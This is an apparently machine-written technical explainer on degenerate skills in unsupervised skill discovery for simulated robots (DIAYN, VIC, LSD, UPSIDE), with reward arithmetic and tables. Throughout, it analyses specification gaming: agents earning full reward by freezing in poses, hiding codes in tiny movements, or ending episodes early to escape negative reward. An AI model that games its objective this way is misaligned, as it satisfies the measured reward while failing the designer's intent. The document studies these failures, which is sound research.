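# Degenerate Skills in Unsupervised Skill Discovery: Why Agents Rewarded for Distinguishable Behaviour Stand Still or End Episodes Early

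## What is unsupervised skill discovery, and what is a degenerate skill?

Unsupervised skill discovery is a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent, usually a simulated robot, learns a set of behaviours before it is given a task. The most common methods replace the task reward with a reward for recognisable behaviour. The agent carries out one of several numbered behaviours, a second neural network predicts the number from the result, and the agent gets a higher reward when the prediction is right. Researchers hope the agent will learn to walk, turn and jump. Sometimes it learns to freeze in a handful of poses instead, and under some versions of the reward it does best by falling over immediately. Such skills are degenerate, meaning that they earn the training reward but are useless for the designer's intended purpose.

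### States, rewards and episodes

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes a state, which for a simulated robot is a list of numbers such as joint angles, velocities and the height of the torso. The agent then chooses an action, such as a set of torques for the robot's joints, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, usually with some randomness. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of future rewards.

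Most algorithms give distant rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. *CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a later skill-discovery method, sets γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

The agent gathers experience in episodes, each of which starts from a standard position. An episode ends when it reaches its time limit, commonly 1,000 steps, or when the environment stops it sooner because the robot has fallen or met some similar condition, which is called early termination. The agent receives no more reward after early termination, so the learning algorithm values everything beyond that point at zero.

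### Why train without a task

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) gives several reasons to let an agent learn skills before giving it a task. Where rewards are sparse, an agent learns nothing until it reaches the goal by chance, and skills that already reach many places make this more likely. Practice in simulation takes almost no human effort, while a reward that depends on human feedback takes a lot. It is also hard to write a reward function that produces the intended behaviour. And in an unfamiliar environment, the designer may not know which tasks the agent could learn.

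The skills can then serve as pretraining. The designer picks the skill that scores best on the new task and trains it further with that task's reward. Laskin and colleagues allow 2 million steps of practice without a task reward and 100,000 with one. The skills can also be used for hierarchical control, in which a higher-level controller chooses among skills instead of torques and lets each choice run for a while. Eysenbach and colleagues used 10 steps per choice for a robot that had to clear hurdles and 100 for one that had to visit waypoints in order. At 100 steps per choice, the controller makes ten decisions in a 1,000-step episode. In both uses, the skills are worth having if they make a later task, called the downstream task, easier.

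### How DIAYN works

Eysenbach and colleagues named their method DIAYN after the title of their paper. It uses a single policy network for all the skills. The network takes the current state and a code z as input, and a skill is the policy with one particular code. Training repeats four steps.

1. Draw a code z at random from N possibilities, each with the same probability p(z) = 1/N.
2. Run the policy for one episode, holding that code fixed throughout.
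3. Train the discriminator q(z|s), a network that takes a single state s and returns a probability for every code, to put more probability on the code the agent was actually following.
4. Give the policy the reward log q(z|s) − log p(z) at each step, and improve it with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

When N = 50, the second part of the reward, −log p(z), equals log 50, or about 3.91. The total reward for a step is then 3.81 if the discriminator gives the right code a probability of 0.9, zero if it gives 1/50 (chance), and about −3.0 if it gives 0.001. The reward for a step cannot exceed log N.

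The policy and discriminator play a cooperative game, which Eysenbach and colleagues consider an advantage over adversarial methods, since those are prone to instability. But both networks do better when the code is easier to read, so neither network's objective discourages an easy solution.

The reward derives from an objective in information theory. Write S for the state, A for the action and Z for the code. H[·] is entropy, the average uncertainty about a quantity, and I(·;·) is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With natural logarithms both come in nats. DIAYN maximises

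F = I(S;Z) + H[A|S] − I(A;Z|S).

The first term is large when the code can be inferred from the state, which happens when each skill controls where the agent goes. The second is the randomness of the actions when all skills are pooled. The third measures how much an action reveals about the code once the state is known. Subtracting it discourages the agent from encoding the skill in torques that have no visible effect. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a robot arm gripping a cup that does not move, where an onlooker cannot tell how hard the arm is gripping.

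Two identities simplify the expression. Mutual information between state and code is I(S;Z) = H[Z] − H[Z|S], and the penalty is I(A;Z|S) = H[A|S] − H[A|S,Z]. Substituting both, the two H[A|S] terms cancel and leave

F = H[Z] − H[Z|S] + H[A|S,Z].

H[Z] reaches its maximum, log N, when codes are chosen uniformly, so DIAYN fixes p(z) as uniform. The middle term improves as the code becomes easier to infer from the state. The last term improves as each skill's actions become more random. Eysenbach and colleagues trained the skills with soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that already includes this kind of randomness bonus, and gave the bonus a weight of 0.1.

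The method relies heavily on that last term to produce usefully varied skills. Eysenbach and colleagues recognised from the start that "a slight difference in states makes two skills distinguishable" without making them different in any way a person would care about, so they encouraged skills to act randomly. A skill that acts randomly near the states another skill visits will stray into them, making the two harder for the discriminator to tell apart. Skills should therefore have to move further apart to stay recognisable.

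One obstacle remains. Computing H[Z|S] requires the true probability p(z|s) of each code given a state, and nobody can sum over all states and skills to get it. The discriminator q(z|s) stands in for it, which turns the objective into a lower bound:

F ≥ H[A|S,Z] + E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)],

where E is the average over codes and over the states their skills visit. The gap between the two sides is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(z|s) and q(z|s), a measure of mismatch that is never negative and vanishes when the discriminator is exactly right. Training the discriminator (step 3) therefore closes the gap, and training the policy (step 4) raises the bound. The quantity inside E is the discriminability reward. Its −log p(z) part, the baseline term, is the same for every code and so has no bearing on which states are most recognisable, though it does bear on how long an agent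 is willing to keep an episode going.

### The method before DIAYN, and two relatives

DIAYN adapts an earlier method built on the same idea, which Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) introduced in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC). They wanted to find everything an agent can reliably do from a given state, and they counted two behaviours as different only if an observer could tell them apart by where they end. The VIC discriminator therefore uses only the final state, and the agent receives the reward log q − log p once, at the end.

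Gregor and colleagues first tested their algorithm on a small grid where the agent could step in four directions or stay put, with a 20 per cent chance of a random push after each step. They gave it 30 equally likely codes, and the skills spread out to separate, localised patches of the grid. When they replaced the simple linear functions with neural networks, the algorithm failed until they alternated between training the policy and training the reward, keeping the other fixed each time. They also described an exploration problem: the discriminator has not yet learned to identify skills in new states, so the agent earns little reward there, which discourages exploration.

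The general form of VIC also learns p(z), so that codes with higher rewards are sampled more often. Eysenbach and colleagues stopped learning p(z), applied the discriminator to every state instead of only the last one, and added the randomness term. They credit these three changes with extending the approach from grids to simulated robots.

Two other methods change the second network's inputs. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (Achiam, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced VALOR, whose discriminator receives only the changes in state between eleven evenly spaced moments across a whole trajectory, so it can't distinguish two skills that stand still in different poses. *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (Sharma, Gu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DADS, which replaces the discriminator with a network that predicts the next state from the current state and the code.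 DADS rewards transitions that are predictable under the agent's own code and unlikely under other codes.

### The simulated bodies and their rules for falling

Most experiments in this field use a few standard bodies from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments that the Farama Foundation now maintains as Gymnasium. According to the foundation's *Hopper*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* pages, Hopper is a flat, one-legged figure with three powered hinges connecting its torso, thigh, lower leg and foot; Ant is a four-legged robot with eight hinges that moves in three dimensions; and Humanoid has two legs, two arms and 17 powered joints. HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner. Walker is a two-legged figure that moves only in a vertical plane. Gymnasium has one version, called Walker2d, and the DeepMind Control suite, a rival collection, has another.

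The bodies differ in whether a fall ends the episode. The thresholds below are the current Gymnasium defaults, with heights in metres. All episodes have a time limit of 1,000 steps.

| Body | Does a fall end the episode? | The episode continues only while |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Yes | the torso is higher than 0.7 and tilts by less than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), and all other state values lie between −100 and 100 |
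| HalfCheetah | No | (no condition) |
| Ant | Only if the torso drops low enough | the torso is between 0.2 and 1.0 high and all state values are finite |
| Humanoid | Yes | the torso is between 1.0 and 2.0 high |
| Walker2d (Gymnasium) | Yes | the torso is between 0.8 and 2.0 high and tilts by no more than 1 radian (about 57 degrees), and all state values are finite |
| Walker (DeepMind Control) | No | (no condition) |

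Hopper has the strictest rule, and even a slight lean ends the episode. Ant's rule doesn't test orientation, so an Ant on its back can continue as long as its torso stays above 0.2. Its episode also ends if it leaps above 1.0. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page states that the body "never terminates". The Farama Foundation's rule for Walker2d combines a height test with a much looser tilt test than Hopper's.

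These rules are part of the environment, so they still apply when the designer removes the task reward. Laskin and colleagues object that ending an episode when the robot loses its balance leaks information about the task, because a supposedly unsupervised agent can learn from it that staying upright matters. In the DeepMind Control suite, every episode lasts 1,000 steps whatever the robot does, so the agent has to discover how to balance without that information.

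Researchers also change the environments' rules. In their Ant experiments, Achiam and colleagues applied a small penalty for falling and let the episode continue. Results for "Ant" or "Walker" from two papers may therefore come from agents with different incentives.

The benchmarks' own rewards include a survival bonus of 1 (Hopper and Ant) or 5 (Humanoid) for each step the robot stays within the permitted range. Agents don't receive these rewards during unsupervised training, but researchers often use them afterwards to score the skills. A skill can therefore get a respectable score without moving the robot. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that an Ant that does nothing for a whole episode scores close to 1,000.

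### Four ways for the skills to disappoint

The best-known degenerate skill is the static pose, in which the agent takes up a recognisable posture and holds it until the episode ends. The optimisation is working correctly in this case, because the DIAYN discriminator identifies the skill from a single state, so a distinctive posture can earn the full reward at every step.

In skills that end episodes early, the agent ends the episode as quickly as the rules allow. This can happen only in environments with a termination rule, which excludes HalfCheetah and the whole DeepMind Control suite. The agent has an incentive to do this when each further step gives negative reward, which the baseline term in DIAYN is meant to prevent.

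Collapse onto a few skills is a fault of the whole set of skills, not of any single one. Eysenbach and colleagues produced it by letting DIAYN learn p(z). At any point in training, the p(z) that maximises H[Z] − H[Z|S] for the current skills is proportional to exp(ℓ(z)), where ℓ(z) is the average of log q(z|s) over the states that skill z visits. If the discriminator typically gives skill A a probability of 0.9 in the states A visits, and skill B a probability of 0.1 in the states B visits, A is sampled nine times as often as B. Skill B then gets a ninth as much practice as A, falls further behind, and is sampled even less often. Eysenbach and colleagues call this the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for advantage that leads to further advantage.

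Eysenbach and colleagues measured the effect of learning p(z) by the effective number of skills, exp(H[Z]), which is 50 when 50 codes are equally likely. With a learned p(z), it fell about tenfold, to roughly five. They ran three random seeds each on HalfCheetah and two classic control problems: inverted pendulum, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and mountain car, in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley. They highlight the size of the drop on the two control problems, and report that training on HalfCheetah also soon sampled only a handful of skills.

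"Diversity Is All You Need" presents the comparison as one between DIAYN and VIC, but its "VIC" is DIAYN with a learned p(z). Gregor and colleagues, who introduced VIC, kept p(z) uniform in their 30-code grid test, so the result is strong evidence against learning p(z) in this way but weaker evidence about VIC as first run. A collapsed agent also scores poorly on its own objective, whereas an agent with fifty distinct frozen poses can reach the maximum. With five codes in use, mutual information cannot exceed log 5, about 1.6 nats, compared with log 50, about 3.9 nats, for fifty codes.

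The remaining outcome is that the agent's codes produce only state differences too small to matter. Achiam and colleagues concluded that agents in complex environments represent codes in trivial ways, for example by "tiling a narrow volume of the state space with contexts" (a context is their word for a code). In a simple environment where the agent steers a point, they gradually raised the number of codes towards a maximum of 1,024, and their agents learned hundreds that the discriminator could tell apart. They warn that the extra codes may only have divided existing behaviours more finely. Their impression from earlier trials was that a larger discriminator network overfits more readily to imperceptible differences.

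Hidden codes and static poses often occur together, but they are separate faults. If fifty skills all run forward at the same speed and differ only slightly in head angle, the robot moves but the codes are hidden. If a robot stands under one code, kneels under another and lies on its side under a third, its skills are static but anyone can tell them apart.

### A judgement about purpose

Whether these behaviours are degenerate depends on what the designer wants. In inverted pendulum, DIAYN found skills that solve the task by holding still, each balancing the pole at a different position along the track. In mountain car, the designer wants the episode to end as soon as possible, and Eysenbach and colleagues suggest removing the baseline term for such environments. Some of their Hopper skills stand in place for the whole episode and score at least 1,000 on the benchmark, which is a success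 if the designer wants balance but a failure if the goal is travel.

Achiam and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the expectations people have when they judge behaviour. Their hardest test used a humanoid called the toddler, whose state has 335 dimensions. After 15,000 rounds of training, the agent had learned only 40 behaviours, all extremely unnatural. They argue that in a body this complex, the movements people regard as natural are a tiny share of all possible movements, and a purely information-theoretic objective does not favour them.

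The literature does not use the word "degenerate" consistently. Eysenbach and colleagues use "degeneracy" for a problem close to collapse, in which the controller of a hierarchical system never selects the weaker skills, so those skills never improve. Laskin and colleagues call skills degenerate when one code covers several different behaviours, which must happen if an agent can do more things than it has codes for. A frozen pose is not degenerate by that definition, because its code produces exactly one behaviour. In the same paper, Laskin and colleagues describe frozen poses among the DIAYN skills for Walker and judge them "not particularly useful for solving the downstream task", but do not call them degenerate.

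## Why can an agent earn full reward by standing still?

A robot that holds a distinctive pose can earn as much discriminability reward as one that has learned to run, because an observer can infer the code from the state almost perfectly even when the states under different codes hardly differ.

### A ceiling at log N

With N equally likely codes, H[Z] is log N, and H[Z|S] cannot fall below zero, so

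I(S;Z) = log N − H[Z|S] ≤ log N.

The agent reaches this ceiling when every state it visits gives away the code, which means that no two skills share a state. An equivalent formula makes the role of distance clearer:

I(S;Z) = E[log p(s|z) − log p(s)].

Here p(s|z) is the share of time skill z spends in state s, and p(s) is the average of these shares over all N skills. If only one skill ever visits s, then p(s) = p(s|z)/N, and the quantity in brackets is log N. The calculation uses only how often each skill visits a state, so two skills that occupy adjoining spots score as well as two at opposite ends of a building.

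Mutual information is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that this divergence reaches its maximum as soon as the skills' states stop overlapping. After that, the agent has no incentive to move the skills further apart. The paper adds that neural networks easily pick up minor numerical differences, so the finished skills often differ only slightly. In practice, most of the incentive disappears before the maximum. With 50 codes, a discriminator that gives the right code a probability of 0.99 already yields a reward of 3.90 out of a possible 3.91.

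### Why the size of a difference does not count

Mutual information also stays the same when someone rescales the states. Let f be any invertible function, meaning that it sends different states to different values. Then

I(S;Z) = I(f(S);Z).

Suppose f stretches a region of the state space to twice its width. The density of visits there, p(s|z), halves for every skill z, and so does the average density over all skills, p(s). Their ratio does not change, and mutual information depends only on that ratio.

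Changing the unit from metres to millimetres does not change the mutual information between skills and states. The same is true of shrinking the behaviour itself. If four skills walk ten metres north, south, east and west, shrinking every path by a factor of 1,000 leaves each skill shifting the torso by only a centimetre. Both sets of skills have the same mutual information if the discriminator can distinguish positions exactly. The rescaling can also be uneven, with a function that compresses ten metres of travel and magnifies one degree of knee bend until the two are the same size.

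*Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the LSD method, concludes that the mutual information objective has infinitely many optima, including both large and small movements. *METRA* (2023) calls mutual information "metric-agnostic" because it does not depend on the distance between states. *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (2021) warns of skills that a discriminator can tell apart even though they stay close to the starting state. All three papers propose rewards that do depend on distance.

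Continuous codes have the same problem. In the version that Park and colleagues analyse, z is a vector of real numbers, the discriminator outputs a guess μ(s), and the reward rises as the squared error ‖z − μ(s)‖² falls. Suppose one component of z ranges from −2 to 2, and the agent expresses it by turning a joint between −0.02 and 0.02 radians. The discriminator only has to learn to multiply the angle by 100, so the agent doesn't have to move any further.

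### Four cells out of a hundred

Laskin and colleagues give an example in an appendix. An agent on a 10 by 10 grid has four equally likely codes. Under each code, it moves to a different cell next to its starting point and stays there. Each of these cells identifies one code, so H[Z|S] is zero. The mutual information is therefore log 4, or 1.386 nats, which is the maximum for four codes, even though the agent has used only four of the 100 cells.

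Writing mutual information the other way round, as H[S] − H[S|Z], does not fix this. The first term rewards coverage because it measures the spread of states over all the skills together, but the second subtracts the spread within each skill. The table compares the four-cell solution with one in which each skill visits the cells in its own quarter of the grid equally often.

| | One cell per skill | 25 cells per skill |
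|---|---|---|
| Cells used | 4 | 100 |
| H[S] | log 4 = 1.386 | log 100 = 4.605 |
| H[S\|Z] | 0 | log 25 = 3.219 |
| I(S;Z) | 1.386 | 1.386 |

Wandering adds 3.219 nats to both terms, so the gain cancels. Laskin and colleagues expect an agent trained on this second form to visit a varied set of states at first, because it explicitly maximises H[S]. But once the discriminator is accurate, the skills can again settle on neighbouring cells.

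The example assumes that the agent can stay in its cell. Gregor and colleagues' grid had an action for staying put, but the one that Eysenbach and colleagues analyse has only four moves, so an agent can stay in place there only by pushing against the outer edge. Even an agent that has to move at every step can shuttle between two cells under each code, and four such skills would still reach log 4 using only eight of the hundred cells. In either case, the brief visit to the shared starting cell lowers the reward slightly, and this loss shrinks as the episode gets longer.

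The maximum reward rises with the number of codes. With 100 codes on the same grid, the agent can reach the maximum of log 100 only by giving every cell its own skill, so it must cover the whole grid. Laskin and colleagues argue that this case has a different drawback, because the agent merely memorises a one-to-one map from codes to cells. In *Direct then Diffuse*, Kamienny, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2021) note more generally that mutual information is greatest with as many skills as states, and that so many skills are particularly hard to learn.

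Adding more skill codes would not force a robot such as Ant to travel, because it could hold a different posture for each code. If a discriminator could tell apart 100 angles of each of Ant's eight hinges, Ant would have 100^8, or 10^16, distinguishable postures without taking a step. Even a million codes would use only a tiny fraction of them.

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) offers a partial defence of the objective. It studies an idealised learner that can assign a probability to every possible policy, instead of using a fixed number of equally likely codes. For some tasks, the best policy is not among the skills that maximise mutual information. But under certain assumptions, the mix of states those skills visit is the best starting point for learning a task chosen by an adversary. This result does little to rule out degenerate skills in an agent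 with 50 equally likely codes, because the agent can earn full reward with any 50 sets of states that do not overlap.

Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, tested DIAYN on MiniGrid, a collection of small grid environments, and concluded that it does not promote exploration there. They argue that the reward favours telling behaviours apart over visiting states evenly, as the four-cell example would suggest, and that the skills can be difficult to learn. The poor exploration may therefore come partly from failed learning, rather than from what the reward's optimum allows.

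### How small a difference is enough

Sensor noise limits the rescaling argument, because a robot that shrinks its movements doesn't shrink its sensors' errors. But the movements can still be very small. Suppose a robot has two codes and holds one joint at a different angle for each, with the angles 0.01 radians apart (a little over half a degree), and the sensor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.001 radians. The best rule is to guess the code whose angle is nearer to the reading. That guess is wrong only if the error exceeds 0.005 radians in the wrong direction, which is five standard deviations and happens about 3 times in 10 million.

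With two codes, mutual information can be at most log 2, or 0.693 nats. The table shows how much more of it the robot could gain by moving its two poses further apart.

| Distance between poses (radians) | Wrong guesses | Mutual information still to gain (nats, at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 31% | 0.62 |
| 0.002 | 16% | 0.44 |
| 0.004 | 2.3% | 0.11 |
| 0.006 | 0.13% | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.00003% | 0.000005 |

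The objective rewards larger differences only up to about half a degree. If the robot then learned to walk ten metres under one of the codes, it would gain at most five millionths of a nat. These figures assume an ideal discriminator. A real network separates small differences less reliably, especially early in training, so larger differences can earn extra reward for a while. On the other hand, simulators commonly report joint angles without sensor noise, so the only scatter comes from the agent's own random actions.

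### Why training drifts towards poses

So far the argument shows only that static skills can be optimal. Running in 50 different directions is also optimal if the discriminator can identify each direction. The learning process must therefore determine which optimum an agent reaches.

Park and colleagues argue in the LSD paper that training settles on whichever optimum is easiest to reach, and that small differences in state are usually a "lower-hanging fruit" than large ones. Each of Ant's hinges has its own motor, so the agent can learn to hold an angle by adjusting a few outputs. Walking requires all eight motors to work together for hundreds of steps, and most early attempts fail. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) extends the point to a robot arm at a table with an object on it. The arm can satisfy the objective by varying its own position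 and joint angles, without learning the harder skill of moving the object. Once an agent has found an easy optimum like this, the reward gives it no incentive to learn harder skills.

Static skills are also more predictable. The LSD paper argues that a predictable trajectory lets the discriminator recover the code more accurately, and it reports that on HalfCheetah and Ant, trained DIAYN agents changed their state less than a random policy did. Movement can reduce reward because a walking robot passes through many postures, and DIAYN's discriminator has to infer the code from each one separately. Suppose two gaits coincide in a tenth of their states. In those states the discriminator can do no better than assign each gait a probability of one half, so each gait loses 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07 nats per step on average. Two static poses that never overlap lose nothing. The loss for the gaits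 disappears if the state includes the robot's position and the gaits lead to different places, but only once the robot has reached those places.

The discount factor makes early reward worth more, so it favours skills that become distinguishable sooner. Suppose that two sets of skills both become fully distinguishable, but one consists of poses that separate within 5 steps and the other of movements that look identical for 50 steps. During those 50 steps the discriminator is at chance and the reward is zero. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a delay of k steps reduces the greatest possible return in a long episode by a fraction 1 − γ^k, which is about 5 per cent for the poses and about 39 per cent for the movements. With γ at 0.995, the other value that Park and colleagues tried in the LSD experiments, the reduction for the movements is about 22 per cent.

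These percentages are calculated from the reward formula, not measured in an experiment. They assume that the skills stay indistinguishable for all 50 steps, but a robot that leans forward under one code and backward under another may reveal the code almost at once and then go on to walk. The calculation therefore shows a disadvantage for behaviours that are slow to diverge, not for movement in general. *UpSkill* (2026), which applies the same family of objectives to language models, notes that later skill-discovery methods deliberately favour long-horizon differences "to avoid trivial short-term variation".

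Eysenbach and colleagues tested DIAYN on a point agent that starts in a narrow hallway leading to a large room. The skills overlap in the hallway and separate in the room, so an agent trained by DIAYN can accept low reward at first in exchange for higher reward later. But a point can vary only its position, so it cannot earn the reward in the hallway by holding a distinctive pose, as a robot could.

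Discriminators are also unsure about states they have not seen before, which makes it still less attractive to leave a pose that already works.

### DIAYN's answer: random actions

Eysenbach and colleagues included the randomness term, H[A|S,Z], precisely to stop skills from settling for slight differences. In an appendix they work out what it does on an N-by-N grid with two skills and four moves. (N is the width of the grid here, and not the number of codes.)

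The appendix of "Diversity Is All You Need" (DIAYN) proves a weaker result than the main text claims. The main text says that the "unique optimum" on gridworlds is an even partition, in which each skill spends equal time in every cell of its own share. If that were true, the four-cell solution could not be optimal under DIAYN.

Its first lemma leaves out the randomness term and shows that splitting the grid into a top half and a bottom half is an optimum. The halves do not overlap, so H[Z|S] is zero, and the codes are equally likely, so H[Z] is log 2, its maximum. The proof does not use the size of the halves, so it works for any two skills that do not overlap. One skill could stand in the top left corner, pushing against the edge, while the other stood in the bottom right.

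The second lemma restores the randomness term at full weight. Each action can be at most as random as a free choice among four moves, which has an entropy of log 4. A skill that roams over half the grid can choose freely almost everywhere. The exception is the row along the border with the other skill, where one of the four moves would take it across. Eysenbach and colleagues credit the cells in that row with three quarters of log 4, which brings the average over all cells to

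H[A|S,Z] = log 4 × (1 − 1/(2N)).

The even partition therefore falls short of the best conceivable score by at most log(4)/(2N), a gap that shrinks toward zero as the grid grows. "Diversity Is All You Need" describes this partition as close to optimal, and the lemma does not rule out a slightly better pair of skills. The lemma does explain why partitions with short borders should score higher under DIAYN, such as a cut across the narrow side of a rectangle or through a doorway between two rooms.

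The randomness term does count against standing still. On a grid 10 cells wide, the even partition and the two skills in opposite corners both have a mutual information of log 2. A skill in a corner can push in either of two directions without leaving its cell, so its actions have an entropy of log 2. The totals, in nats, are as follows.

| Weight on action randomness | Even partition | Two opposite corners |
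|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 (as in the lemma) | 2.010 | 1.386 |
| 0.1 (as in the robot experiments) | 0.825 | 0.762 |

At full weight, standing in the corners lowers the score by almost a third. Eysenbach and colleagues chose a weight of 0.1 for their experiments because it gave a good balance between exploration and discriminability. At that weight, the reduction is less than 8 per cent. The term breaks the tie in favour of roaming, but only weakly, and an agent might well stay in the corners if that is much easier to learn.

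### Why the protection may weaken on a robot

A robot can act randomly and still stay where it is. Its actions are torques, and if they vary at random from one step to the next, many of their effects cancel. Joint stops, friction and the weight of the body absorb much of the rest. The agent earns the randomness bonus for the torques themselves, whether or not the robot goes anywhere. On a grid, by contrast, a random action moves the agent by a whole cell unless it is at the edge, so an agent in the interior cannot both act randomly and stay where it is.

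Random torques make a pose wobble, so two poses must differ by more than the wobble to be told apart. If a joint wobbles with a standard deviation of 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), two poses 0.5 radians apart (about 29 degrees) are as easy to distinguish as the two in the sensor example. A robot can bend a knee by 29 degrees without taking a step. Standing and lying on its back are even harder to confuse for a four-legged robot, because small random twitches are unlikely to roll it onto its feet. It can therefore act randomly in either posture with little risk of confusion.

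The LSD experiments suggest that a better setting of the randomness weight does not cure the problem, which supports this argument from mechanics. Park and colleagues tried six fixed weights from 0.003 to 1, as well as automatic adjustment, for each method they compared. With the settings they selected, DIAYN still learned to hold postures on Ant.

Raising the weight can also make a skill less reliable at reaching any particular place because, as Kamienny and colleagues observe, a highly random policy ends up in widely scattered states, which increases H[S|Z]. Randomness spreads a skill locally while discriminability requires it to be consistent, so the two terms conflict. Their method, UPSIDE, addresses this by splitting each policy into a directed part with little randomness, which travels to a region, and then a diffusing part, which takes random actions around it. UPSIDE applies the discriminator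 only to states from the diffusing part, so the directed part has to bring the agent to a region where even random behaviour is recognisable. This keeps the incentive to spread out without random actions disrupting travel to the region, although UPSIDE still measures success by discriminability and not by distance.

### Codes hidden in small movements

*Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (Xie, Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2020) describes how a robot that does move can exploit the same loophole. The agent receives a task reward plus a bonus for mutual information between the code and the states that follow. It learns a world model, a network that predicts future states, and practises inside it. A second network, the skill predictor, guesses the code from a sequence of these predicted states.

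If the world is deterministic and the model is accurate, the model can predict small details with great confidence. Xie and colleagues imagine a walking four-legged robot that lifts one foot by either 9 or 10 centimetres at a certain moment. The extra centimetre makes almost no difference to the walk, but the policy can use it to signal the code. The predictor can then easily distinguish skills that look the same to a person. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that turns clockwise under every code displayed, despite the bonus.

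Their remedy is to add random noise to the predictor's input, which removes the invariance to rescaling. The noise has a fixed size, so shrinking the movements makes them harder for the predictor to tell apart. Suppose the noise on foot height has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The predictor would then confuse lifts of 9 and 10 centimetres about 31 per cent of the time. To bring the error rate back down to 3 in 10 million, the two lifts would have to differ by 10 centimetres, which a person could see.

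The reward still has a ceiling, so once the lifts differ by 10 centimetres, the agent gains almost nothing by increasing the difference or walking somewhere else. Averaging over several steps may also reduce the effect of the noise. Xie and colleagues hold each skill for 10 steps. If the noise at each step is independent and the policy maintains a 1-centimetre difference throughout, a predictor that averages the ten readings guesses wrong about 6 per cent of the time instead of 31.

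The designer also has to choose how much noise to add to each part of the state, and so decides which differences between skills should count. A centimetre of foot height has no natural equivalent in joint velocity or torso angle. Heavy noise on the joints and light noise on the position would push the agent towards travelling to different places, while the reverse would push it towards holding different poses.

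## When does it pay an agent to end the episode early?

A robot that freezes in a pose collects its reward until the time limit. Under a slightly different reward, the same robot would do best by falling over within the first few steps. Whether freezing or falling is better depends on the sign of the reward for a typical step. Each extra step raises the agent's total if that reward is positive and lowers it if the reward is negative, in which case the robot does better to end the episode by falling.

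### The arithmetic

Learning algorithms count any reward after the end of an episode as zero. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) represents this convention with an absorbing state, an imaginary state that the agent enters when the episode ends, never leaves, and earns nothing in. So at every step the agent chooses between the reward it expects from continuing and a guaranteed zero.

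Suppose DIAYN has 20 skills and the discriminator always gives the right code a probability of 0.5. The baseline term, −log p(z), is log 20, or about 3.00, and log 0.5 is about −0.69, so the reward is about 2.30 per step. An agent that survives for 1,000 steps collects 2,303, and one that falls at step 10 collects 23. Without the baseline term, the reward is −0.69 per step and the totals become −693 and −7, so removing a constant makes falling early the better policy.

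The next table repeats the calculation for other probabilities.

| Probability given to the right code | Baseline: per step | Baseline: 1,000 steps | Baseline: fall at step 10 | No baseline: per step | No baseline: 1,000 steps | No baseline: fall at step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.89 | 2,890 | 29 | −0.11 | −105 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 2,303 | 23 | −0.69 | −693 | −7 |
| 0.05 (chance) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.00 | −2,996 | −30 |
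| 0.01 | −1.61 | −1,609 | −16 | −4.61 | −4,605 | −46 |

Without the baseline term, the reward at each step is the logarithm of a probability, so it can't rise above zero however recognisable the skill is. A better discriminator reduces the penalty for each extra step, but surviving longer still never increases the agent's total reward.

Discounting shrinks these totals without changing their order. With a discount factor of 0.99, a probability of 0.5 and the baseline term present, the total is about 230 for surviving and 22 for falling. Without the term, the totals are about −69 for surviving and −7 for falling.

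Soft actor-critic also adds a randomness bonus at every step, which slightly changes the incentive to end the episode early. Hopper has three motors that take commands between −1 and 1, and uniformly random commands have an entropy of 3 log 2, or 2.08 nats. At DIAYN's weight of 0.1, this adds about 0.21 per step. Without the baseline term, that would make survival worthwhile if the discriminator gave the right code a probability of 0.9, but not if it gave 0.5. The bonus can also be negative, because the entropy of a continuous quantity falls below zero when its distribution is narrow enough. If each command follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bonus is about −0.27 per step, so it reduces a precise controller's total reward with every step the controller stays upright.

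### DIAYN's reasons for keeping the baseline term

Eysenbach and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the baseline term, even though it doesn't depend on what the policy does.

The first starts from a robot whose episodes never end, but which eventually reaches a state it cannot leave, for example because all its sensors have broken. All the skills look alike there, so the discriminator can only guess, and log q equals −log N at every later step. In practice, the experimenter would rather restart the robot than leave it in that state. Adding log N to the reward at every step makes the restart harmless, because the reward for a pure guess becomes zero, which is the value the learning algorithm already assigns to everything after the end of an episode. With 20 skills and a probability of 0.5, the robot would receive −0.69 per step before the breakdown and −3.00 per step after it if the baseline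 term were left out. Delaying the breakdown by one step is therefore worth 2.30, the same as surviving one more step when the baseline term is included.

The argument depends on the ending erasing the differences between skills. Broken sensors would do that, but a fall may not. A Hopper that has fallen forwards looks different from one that has fallen backwards, and the discriminator could distinguish them if the simulation kept running. Because the termination rule cuts off the reward for this, the baseline term gives a fallen robot the same value as one whose skill the discriminator cannot identify.

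The second reason, shown in the table, is that the term gives the agent an incentive to stay alive. If the discriminator does better than chance, q(z|s) is at least p(z), so the reward is never negative. Without the term, Eysenbach and colleagues write, "an optimal agent would end the episode as soon as possible".

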